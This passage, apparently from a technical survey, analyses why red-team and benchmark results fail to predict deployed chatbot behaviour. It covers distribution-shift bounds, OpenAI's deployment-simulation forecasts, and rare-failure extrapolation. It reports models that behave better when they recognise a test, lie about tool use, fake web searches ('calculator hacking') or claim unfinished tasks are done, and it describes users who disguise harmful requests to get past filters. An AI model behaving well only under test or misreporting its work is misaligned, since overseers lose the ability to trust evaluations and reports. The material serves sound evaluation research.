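Kaur also measured distances between whole sets of prompts. AdvBench and HarmBench were 0.014 to 0.022 apart, and the distance from either benchmark to the users' questions was 0.014 to 0.020. By this measure, switching from one benchmark to the other changes the distribution about as much as switching to ordinary chat. Running both benchmarks therefore doesn't replace sampling what users send.

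These results concern ordinary use only. Real traffic also contains deliberate attacks, and if attacks make up a fraction a of it, then

target error = (1 − a) · error on ordinary prompts + a · error on attacks.

A benchmark could be far from homework questions and close to what real attackers write, as its designers intend. Kaur makes no claim about how close benchmarks are to real attacks, because measuring that would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. Kaur thinks building one should come before enlarging the existing benchmarks.

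### Why similarity is not a divergence

None of the bounds contains a similarity score. If similarity is the usual cosine measure, the average similarity between two sets depends only on the average embedding of each set. The squared distance between those two averages is

similarity within S + similarity within T − 2 · similarity between S and T.

A low similarity between S and T is therefore hard to interpret without the similarity within T. Users ask about many different things, so two of their questions probably have little in common. If the average similarity between users' questions were 0.05, a user's question would on average be slightly more similar to a benchmark prompt (0.055) than to another user's question. The squared distance would be 0.19 + 0.05 − 0.11 = 0.13, mainly because the benchmark is so narrow.

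The HΔH-divergence instead measures how much S and T differ in the probability that two filters in H disagree. Suppose the red team writes in English, users write in French, and every filter in H first translates the prompt into English. Word counts would show almost no similarity, but the divergence could be zero. Conversely, "How do I get into my house without a key?" and "How do I get into a house without a key?" have nearly identical embeddings, but a filter might reasonably pass the first and flag the second. If users mostly send the first and the red team mostly wrote the second, the embedding similarity is high but the divergence can be large.

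One of the distances Kaur reports, the maximum mean discrepancy, appears in one of Breitholtz and Johansson's four bounds. It is the largest difference between S and T in the average of any function from a chosen class of smooth functions of the embedding. To bound the target error with it, a tester has to assume that the model's failure probability belongs to that class, so that the model fails about equally often on prompts with similar embeddings. Kaur does not take this step, and treats the separation only as a reason not to assume that results on S carry over to T.

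A domain classifier trained on the same prompts would probably distinguish the benchmark prompts from ordinary chat with very few errors, so the basic bound would be vacuous for a rich class of filters.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, reduced the distance between S and T by taking their test prompts from real traffic. Their method, deployment simulation, forecasts how a new model will behave from conversations that users had with an older one:

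1. Draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message. This part is called the prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count the known kinds with a fixed automatic grader. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

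Here S is the distribution of prefixes from the old model's users, and T is the distribution from the new model's users. The new model also classifies replayed conversations as tests far less often than it classifies conventional evaluations as tests.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, coding tools, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so their target distribution is only part of the real traffic. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some were disallowed content, such as hate speech, and others were forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing a tool's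 output.

GPT-5.4's results on Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of real conversations that earlier models handled badly, allow a direct comparison between a source error and a target error.

| Kind of misbehaviour | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures among all replies in use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | 331 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | 1,234 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | 61 |
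| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% | 146 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 0.011% | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% | 0 |

The percentages on Challenging Prompts are shares of difficult conversations about each subject, while the percentages in use are shares of all replies on any subject. Much of each ratio therefore reflects how seldom users raise the subject. But no single factor would convert the test rates into rates in use, since the ratio for graphic violence is 20 times the ratio for sexual content. The ranking also changes, with sexual content moving from third to first. In the last two rows, the model had a failure rate of zero on the test but still failed in use.

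### Forecasts and outcomes

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April, before first looking at the outcomes on 21 April. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the forecasts pre-registered without mentioning that the final versions were made after release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

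The easiest thing to forecast is whether a rate will rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's predictions with those from Challenging Prompts for nine kinds of disallowed content across three launches, or 27 cases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and Challenging Prompts seven times (54%). Across all 27 cases, the simulation was correct 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

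Three of the five cases that account for the difference between 12 and seven concern extremism. In those three, the old and new models both scored 0% on Challenging Prompts, and the comparison counted the tie as a wrong prediction. The simulation was right, but on very little evidence. In two of the three cases, its rate rose from 0.7 or 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies. After allowing for the small correction that keeps rates above zero, this is the difference between one flagged reply and two in a sample of 200,000. Challenging Prompts did not beat the simulation in any of the 13 cases, which is encouraging, but 13 cases from successive versions of one product are a small sample.

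Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, the logarithms of the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91. That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common from one model to the next, so a forecast of no change would probably also have a high correlation.

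Williams and colleagues mainly predicted that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates better than reusing GPT-5.2's rates would. They also predicted that it would do better than estimates from Challenging Prompts. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of failures, then averaged the scores over the kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives the p-values, where a small value means the simulation's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

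| Version of the analysis | Against the previous model's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, blind to outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The main hypothesis failed in every version. The final analysis corrects an error in the estimates from Challenging Prompts and a mistyped rate for GPT-5.2, both of which had favoured the simulation. Williams and colleagues made these corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they do not present the 0.047 as confirmation of the second hypothesis.

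The failure of the main hypothesis depends heavily on a few common kinds of misbehaviour, because the scoring rule gives them the most weight. For fabricated facts, the simulation predicted 127 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 322 and GPT-5.2's rate had been 268. Without this kind, the simulation would have had the better average. But its good score elsewhere also comes largely from one kind, the model lying about its tools, where the rate rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 and the simulation predicted 198.

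The simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000, 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

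When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave a closer forecast of the new rate than the previous rate did in eight of 11 cases. When the rate changed by less, the simulation was closer in three of nine. This is partly true by definition, because the previous rate is a good forecast when little changes. The pattern is also of limited use to a developer, since nobody knows before release which rates will change. If the simulation forecasts a large change, the change could be real or an error in the simulation.

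### Looking for new kinds of misbehaviour

A forecast covers only the kinds of misbehaviour on the list, so Williams and colleagues also used an automatic audit to search for new ones. They later ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's deployment, and it found calculator hacking, which had first appeared with that model. This is one success, on a fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

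For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. They conclude that none occurred at a rate of about 0.003% or more. The zero-failure formula would give a much lower limit of 0.0004%. Their limit is higher because they assume the audit notices a behaviour only if it occurs at least ten times, and because they allow for up to ten new kinds at once. The conclusion also requires the audit to catch every behaviour that occurs ten times or more, which they assumed rather than measured.

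### Prompt shift and environment mismatch

A forecast can be wrong because the new model's users send different prompts, or because the model behaves differently in simulation than in use, for example when a simulated web search returns different results. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by running an extra simulation in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own deployment.

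| Comparison for GPT-5.4 | Source of error it isolates |
|---|---|
| Simulation on GPT-5.2's prefixes and simulation on GPT-5.4's prefixes | Prompt shift |
| Simulation on GPT-5.4's prefixes and real rate | Environment mismatch |
| Simulation on GPT-5.2's prefixes and real rate | Total forecast error |

The same split can be written in terms of failure probabilities. Let S be the distribution of GPT-5.2's prefixes and T that of GPT-5.4's. For a prefix x, let g(x) be the probability that GPT-5.4 fails in the simulation and u(x) the probability that it fails in use. Then

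target error − forecast = Σ g(x) · [T(x) − S(x)] + Σ T(x) · [u(x) − g(x)].

The first sum, prompt shift, has the same form as the gap under covariate shift, so in principle importance weights can correct it and a divergence can bound it. The covariate shift assumption fails for the second sum, environment mismatch, because the same prefix has a different failure probability in the simulation than in deployment.

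The two errors can partly cancel, for instance when the simulation makes failures too rare and the old prefixes make them too common. For GPT-5.4, environment mismatch caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. If so, environment mismatch alone must have made the forecast for calculator hacking too low by a factor of at least eight.

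Comparing prompts could not have revealed that error, and reweighting them could not have corrected it. The same was true in the tests by Priye and colleagues where only the outcomes changed. For the covariate shift assumption to hold again, the developer would have to treat everything the model depends on, such as web pages, files and hidden instructions, as part of the input, and the simulation lacked a record of all these things. However, Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves users.

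Developers can measure environment mismatch before a release by replaying the old model on its own users' conversations and comparing the results with the rates they recorded during deployment. Prompt shift is harder to measure, because T does not exist until the new model has users.

The small prompt shift in this study is also a favourable case, because successive versions of ChatGPT served much the same public a few months apart. Even so, the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues take this as a reason to replay only the most recent conversations, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these weeks, which may explain some of the variation. They warn against assuming that the method would work for a model with substantially new abilities.

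### Later forecasts and simulated tools

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the method to GPT-5.6 Sol, using prefixes from GPT-5.5's users. To check the environment, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The typical simulated rate was within a factor of 1.2 of the real one, and the larger errors were mostly in rare categories, where chance could explain them.

To forecast changes, OpenAI compared the simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, rather than with the old model's real rate. If simulation halves the apparent rate of a failure for both models, the ratio between their rates is still correct. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. These were the only changes that passed a significance test at the 10% level. About one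 in ten unchanged categories would also pass such a test, and OpenAI did not correct for this.

OpenAI had published similar estimates for GPT-5.5. It then changed the simulation so much that nobody could fairly check those estimates against the real rates. Improving a simulation between forecast and outcome is understandable, but it removes the main advantage of a forecast over an ordinary test score, which is that a forecast can be checked against what happens in deployment.

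Environment mismatch is most serious for AI agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a study of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools. The second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only network services.

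To measure realism, a judge model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to say which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of this help and 49.5% when the imitator had all of it. The judge works much like a domain classifier, so a better judge might still tell the two apart. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions gives more direct evidence, because the rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones.

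OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The tasks came from OpenAI's employees, who may use coding agents differently from its customers.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers do not have recent ChatGPT logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether a public dataset could replace them. WildChat contains conversations from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the failure rates with those in real use.

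The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are good given that the WildChat prompts are two to three years old, but they are much less useful for choosing between two similar models than for telling common failures from rare ones.

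*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. It found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies is compatible with a real rate of about 1 to 110. The correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and real rates was 0.65, compared with 0.91 for forecasts from recent conversations.

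The forecasts were worst for six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the other kinds, but an average error factor of only 3.6 for all eight kinds of misalignment, which include the six. An error factor cannot be below 1, so errors 37 times as large would make that average at least 28. The two figures must measure error differently, and the exact ratio means little, but the forecasts for the six kinds were also significantly worse on a separate statistical score. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations used had no more than two user messages, so they contain little of the long work with tools in which such failures occur.

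Outside researchers also cannot usually see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its reply. This reasoning helps the grader recognise dishonesty. Without it, Williams and colleagues found that the average error on misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance, but Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

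Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts on 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. This agreement does not show that either ranking matches how the models behave in deployment. They suggest that both methods may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as invented facts, rather than the serious misbehaviour Petri is designed to find.

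### What outsiders can check

In every comparison with real use, OpenAI tested its own models on its own logs with its own graders. A limited search found no independent replication. Outside researchers could repeat the WildChat forecasts, but only a developer can supply the real rates to compare them with. The registered hypotheses are public, and Williams and colleagues report the one that failed and their mistakes in detail. This makes selective reporting less of a worry.

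The same grader produces both the forecast and the rate measured in deployment, so agreement between them shows that the simulation resembles deployment, but it does not show that the grader is right. To find the grader's errors, human reviewers would have to check a random sample of the replies, including those that the grader passed.

### Forecasting rare failures without a shift

Even if S and T are identical, a test can miss failures because it is much smaller than the deployment. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages.

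Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from small tests in which none has occurred. They use each prompt's failure probability g(x), which they can measure even when it is far too low for a failure to appear in a single reply. They forecast that the highest failure probability among n deployment prompts will be about Q(n), the value that only one prompt in n exceeds.

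Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = K · n^(−c),

where K and c are constants that depend on the model and the prompts. Jones and colleagues estimate them from the ten riskiest prompts in the test and then extend the curve to larger n.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as n grows tenfold. According to the formula, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The riskiest prompt in a deployment of 100,000 should therefore fail about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for the riskiest in the test.

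Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information that a language model had written. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over all the test sizes they tried, it was within that range 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the prompts rather than only the riskiest, was too low 72% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies, they correctly forecast in 75% of cases when the highest failure probability would exceed one half.

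The prompts used to simulate deployment came from the same generator as the test prompts, so S and T were identical by design. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. In the earlier example of a rarely tested language, even a perfect forecast for larger samples from S would imply that failures on 40% of users' prompts are rare.

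Jones and colleagues suggest taking the test prompts from past usage, as deployment simulation does. A developer could then extrapolate the curve from replayed conversations, but would have to estimate a failure probability for each one, which may require hundreds of replies per conversation. Prompt shift and environment mismatch would add further error to the extrapolated estimate. Williams and colleagues propose oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results, but point out that this would still miss failures that require a new ability if nothing in the old conversations leads the model to use it.

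## When the model, the test set or the users react to testing

Every bound so far assumes that testing changes nothing. It treats the model as having one failure probability per prompt, the test prompts as a fresh sample from S, and users' prompts as drawn from a fixed T. In practice, a model may behave better on prompts that look like tests, developers train models on the prompts that exposed failures, and users reword their requests when a model refuses them.

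### A test detector is a domain classifier

Williams and colleagues measured how easily a language model can recognise a test. They collected records of GPT-5.2 responding to users and to evaluations, including coding tasks, mathematics problems and tests for deception. They then asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify each complete record as real use or evaluation. The copy correctly classified between 98.9% and 100% of the records in every group of evaluations, but it also mistook 5.38% of the records from real use for tests. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. The users it mistook for testers were largely trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

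If the evaluations are S and real use is T, the detector is a domain classifier. It misclassifies at most 1.1% of S and 5.38% of T, so its error e is at most 3.24%, and

1 − 2e ≥ 0.935.

Apart from sampling error, the total variation distance between the two sets of records is therefore at least 0.935. The same bound holds for the inputs alone, counting tools and hidden instructions as well as the prompt. GPT-5.2 wrote the replies in both sets, so a given input leads to the same distribution of replies in each, and the whole difference comes from the inputs. None of the evaluations was a set of harmful requests like AdvBench, so the exact figure may not apply to a typical red-team test.

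Whether the basic bound is vacuous depends on H, which for a finished chatbot is a set of possible failure patterns. Suppose H includes "never fails" and "fails on every input that the detector classifies as real use". These disagree on at most 1.1% of S and on 94.6% of T, so half the divergence is at least 0.935, and the bound allows a target error of more than 93% even after a perfect test result. The second pattern describes a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Excluding it could give a smaller bound, but the developer would then be assuming that the model does not react to testing in this way.

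The bound is the same whatever makes a model behave differently in tests than in deployment. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has overfitted to regularities in the tests from one that pursues different objectives inside and outside them. The paper points out that nobody can tell which is which by observing behaviour within the evaluation. It also notes that the cue the model responds to need not identify a test with certainty, because any correlation with the test setting is enough.

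### Covariate shift can hold while the guarantee is empty

A model that behaves differently under test can still satisfy the covariate shift assumption, because the cues that distinguish a test from real use are part of the input. A request with an exam-style heading and the same request without one are two different inputs, and each has its own failure probability, which is the same in testing and in use. Even a model that fails on every input without a cue and on no input with one satisfies the assumption.

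Reweighting is therefore still valid in principle, but there is almost no data for it. Inputs that the detector classifies as real use make up 94.6% of T and at most 1.1% of S, so their average weight is at least 0.946/0.011 = 86. A test with 1,000 evaluation prompts contains at most about 11 of them. If the model fails on none of the 11, its failure rate on such inputs could still be as high as 24%. If the detection rate is 100%, the sample contains no such inputs.

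The assumption fails if the tester's description of the input leaves out the cue, which can happen when a simulated environment differs from the real one.

### Replayed conversations contain fewer cues

Deployment simulation avoids most cues because its prompts come from real conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations, the detection rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real use, so it was at most 14%. The detector's results therefore give a lower bound of at most 0.09 on the total variation distance, compared with 0.935 for the ordinary evaluations. The true distance may be larger, because a better detector could find cues that this one missed.

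This experiment tested only the replay environment, because the conversations came from GPT-5.2's own users. Conversations from an older model's users could contain other cues. GPT-5.4 provides some evidence on this. When it answered GPT-5.2's users in the simulation, 2.7 of every 100,000 replies included a statement in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. The rate in deployment was 2.2 per 100,000.

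Replay cannot remove the cues from tests of situations that rarely occur in the logs. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform. A model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. But if the same tasks were equally common in deployment, the model would be equally suspicious there, and the test would still be representative. The divergence likewise depends on the difference between how often a detector labels S and T as tests, so a detector that labels 60% of each as tests adds nothing to it.

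Recognising an attack is also different from recognising a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the model Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most of its developer's safety evaluations as it did on deployment prompts. The exception was the jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards and in which Beam sometimes described the user as attempting a jailbreak. It could describe a real attacker the same way, and the developer thinks this may help it resist attacks.

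### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A successful detector shows only that a model could treat tests differently. Experiments that add or remove a cue that the model is being tested give more direct evidence of whether it does. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, put a note before each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. With the note, the models more often mentioned being tested, and their answers were much less biased.

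The paper presents this as reassuring about its main results. If the models had already been treating the unmarked prompts as tests, the note should have changed nothing, so hidden awareness of being tested probably did not cause the bias. The result is also a warning for testers, because an evaluation that looked as much like a test as the marked prompts did would have missed much of the bias. However, an explicit note is an unusually strong cue, and an exam-style format may have a smaller effect.

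*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) changed the models' internal activations (the numbers a network computes while processing text) instead of the prompts. Shifting these activations towards or away from test awareness affected the models' behaviour on safety tasks, but the effect differed between models.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates reasoning that treats a request as a test of the model's abilities from reasoning that treats it as a test of its limits. In the paper's experiments, compliance with a set of dangerous requests was 24 to 46 percentage points higher with the first kind of reasoning in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. If users' requests prompt neither kind, the source error could be above or below the target error, and the overall rate of awareness would not be enough to tell which.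 The paper therefore recommends reporting the two kinds separately.

The evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the AI Security Institute, which found that newer open-weight models more often mention that they are being tested, and that this inflates their measured safety. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff concluded in a 2026 paper that evaluation awareness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

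Better behaviour in tests is not in itself evidence of a plan to deceive. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Pushing the model's activations in directions associated with sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, raised evaluation awareness about as much as pushing them in directions associated with scheming.

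### Awareness that models do not put into words

Developers often search a model's reasoning for statements that it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models in scenarios that tempt an AI agent to misbehave and found that most of them made almost no such statements. The absence of these statements is weak evidence that a model did not recognize the test, because it may distinguish tests from real use without saying so.

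Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a distinction between evaluation and real use in the activations of six open-weight models. They used 16 pairs of prompts from Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) that differed only in whether they described an evaluation or a conversation with a user. They took the average difference in activations as a direction and scored other prompts by their position along it. The scores separated prompts in an honesty benchmark from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen benchmark prompt scores as more evaluation-like than a randomly chosen user prompt, so guessing gives 0.5.

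This result also implies a minimum distance between the two sets of prompts. If their total variation distance is d, no score can have an AUROC above

½ + d − ½d².

An AUROC of 0.7 therefore means that d is at least 0.23. This lower bound is far below 0.935, but it comes from a single direction in the activations, and other features could separate the prompts better.

A judge model rated at least 93.9% of each model's replies to the benchmark as showing no sign of awareness. The correlation between the internal score and the judge's score was always below 0.19, and for most models it was no higher than for random directions. Heidari and colleagues conclude that testers need several measures of awareness, and they do not claim that the models behaved strategically.

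*Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* analyzed 32,000 responses from six models and found that test-like wording in the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than test awareness expressed in the reasoning did. It is one person's correlational study, but it supports comparing the inputs in S and T directly.

Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Kaur observes that if a model follows a single policy whenever it infers that it is under test, there is a limit to how much evidence all those tests can provide together. Suppose 20% of unsafe models would behave well in every test they recognise. An unsafe model then has at least a 20% chance of passing any number of such tests, while a safe model's chance is at most 100%. A clean record can therefore reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by at most a factor of five. A tester who starts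 with even odds cannot get the probability that the model is unsafe below one in six, however many prompts the test has.

Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator once declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### Retesting a model on prompts used to patch it

Once a developer uses red-team prompts to repair a model, those prompts become less useful for measuring it. Suppose a model fails on 52 of 520 prompts, and the developer adds a rule that blocks exactly those 52. A second test on the same prompts finds no failures, and the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate. On new prompts from S, the model still fails about 10% of the time. The formula requires a model chosen before the tester drew the prompts, but the developer based this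 patch on them.

Real patches usually cover more than the exact wording, so the true source error will probably fall too. But the second test doesn't measure by how much, so the first term of the basic bound is unknown even before any shift from S to T.

Using the test to choose between models causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of a model, each with a true source error of 1%, and releases one that passes all 520 prompts. Each version has a 0.5% chance of passing, so if the results are independent, there is a 42% chance that at least one does. If the developer fixed all the versions in advance, they can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error by 100, which raises the limit from 0.57% to 1.45%. This correction does not work for a patch that was not chosen from a fixed set of options.

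### When a test still works on prompts the model has seen

Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks when a tester can measure a model accurately even though its developer may have trained on the test. The tester and the developer have the same labelled sample. The developer may build any model, and the tester sees only the model's answers on that sample. Talwar proves that accurate evaluation is possible only if the distribution is close to having small support, meaning that a limited number of inputs account for almost all of its probability.

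The proof compares two models that give identical answers on the sample. On all other prompts, one is always right and the other always wrong. If the sample's prompts account for 10% of S, the two models' error rates on S differ by 90 percentage points. The tester sees the same answers from both and has to give the same estimate, so the estimate is wrong by at least 45 percentage points for one of them. Knowing S and every correct label would not help, because the tester still wouldn't know how the model behaves on other prompts.

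If a tester can estimate the error rate from k examples to within a on average, then some set of k or fewer inputs must make up at least 1 − 2a of the distribution S. To be accurate to within 5 percentage points on average, the tester needs k to be large enough that some set of k or fewer prompts makes up at least 90% of S.

Some applications meet this condition. Talwar's example is a chatbot for a transit agency, where many people ask the price of a monthly pass. It doesn't matter whether the model has trained on that question, as long as it answers correctly, because users will ask the same question again. Similarly, in a collection of Reddit posts with 3.46 million distinct words, 10,000 words made up nearly 93% of the text, so developers could test a speech program on a fairly small vocabulary.

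Red-team prompts are usually long and rarely recur word for word. Talwar's method for evaluating a model on old prompts counts every input outside the recorded set as a failure. If no prompt recurs, the method estimates a failure rate of 100%, which is a valid but vacuous upper bound.

Even when the condition holds, testing on old prompts takes far more examples than testing on fresh ones. Suppose 1,000 prompts cover 98% of S. To estimate a filter's error within 5 points at 95% confidence, Talwar's formula requires about 15 million examples. With fresh labelled prompts, about 740 would be enough. Talwar also proves that, in the worst case, any method needs most of these extra examples.

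A tester could reduce the number of distinct inputs by grouping prompts by meaning. Talwar cites a study in which 66 tasks covered more than 30% of ChatGPT prompts. But a patch may fix the tested wordings of a request and miss others, so the model may not treat all prompts in a group alike. Reweighting by broad kinds of prompt has the same weakness.

The impossibility result assumes that a developer may build the worst possible model, and Talwar leaves open what reasonable restrictions on the developer would achieve. In practice, image classifiers were noticeably less accurate on new images than on long-used benchmarks, but their ranking stayed largely the same. Reused red-team prompts might therefore still help a developer choose between two models, even when they give the wrong failure rate for both.

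Talwar also considers testers who can put fresh, unlabelled inputs to the model. This helps when the correct labels follow a rigid mathematical rule that lets the tester infer the right answer for one input from the model's answers on others. Harmfulness has no known rule like this. In practice, testers can instead keep some prompts away from anyone who trains the model, or collect new ones for each test. To compare results over time, they must still draw new prompts from the same S. A red team that knows about a patch will try something else, so the failure rate may rise even though the model has improved.

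### Users who respond to the model

Talwar's theorems assume a fixed distribution, and he explicitly excludes users who respond to the model and attackers who exploit its weaknesses. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a framework for cases where deploying a model changes the data it receives. For example, a traffic forecast can change which roads drivers take. In this framework each model has its own target distribution, so T becomes T(h), the distribution of prompts users send when h is in use.

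Suppose a developer has measured user prompts under the old filter and wants to release a new one. If the correct label for each prompt stays the same, then

new filter's error on new T ≤ its error on old T + total variation distance between old and new T.

The basic bound can limit the first term on the right. Together they give

target error after release ≤ source error + ½ divergence between S and old T + λ + movement of T,

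where the movement is the total variation distance in the first formula. The developer cannot measure it before release, because the new T doesn't yet exist.

In the running example, suppose the old filter flags nothing and the new one flags direct harmful requests. On the old T, the new filter misses only the disguised requests, which are 2% of prompts. If everyone who sent direct requests now disguises them, disguised requests rise to 3% of T. T has then moved by 0.01, and the target error is 0.03, which equals the limit from the first formula.

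A developer could assume that T moves by at most κ times the size of the patch, measured as the share of old user prompts on which the two filters disagree. Here the filters disagree on 1%, so κ is 1. But if news of a working disguise spreads and each blocked request leads to five disguised ones, seven out of every 104 prompts are disguised requests. The target error is then 6.7%, T has moved by 0.047, and κ is 4.7. The developer could not have learned this value from the red-team test or the old traffic.

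Perdomo and colleagues make a similar assumption, which they call sensitivity. They measure the size of a patch by the change in the model's parameters, and the movement of the data by the Wasserstein distance, which depends on both how much probability moves and how far it moves. A slight rewording is therefore a small movement. This measure suits a loss that changes gradually with the input. But a safety filter may block one wording and miss another that is almost identical, so a small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee a small change in the filter's error.

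### Whether repeated patching settles down

Developers often respond to a shift by retraining on recent data, which causes another shift. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges if the sensitivity ε is less than γ/β, where γ measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum and β measures how quickly its gradient changes. Each round multiplies the distance to the end point by at most εβ/γ. If β/γ is 5 and ε is 0.1, the distance at least halves each round. If ε is 0.3, the theorem gives no guarantee.

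The end point is a stable model, which is the best model for the data that results from deploying it. It may not have the lowest possible error, since another model might lead users to send easier prompts. The theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. The loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex.

Patching can go on forever. Suppose attackers send 2% of all prompts and know two disguises, a novel and a film script. The developer can block only one, because blocking both would refuse too many genuine writers. Each week, the developer blocks the disguise that attackers used the week before, and the attackers switch to the other. Each new filter has zero measured error on a fresh, correctly labelled sample of the previous week's prompts, but it misses every attack in the week it is used, so its target error is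 2%.

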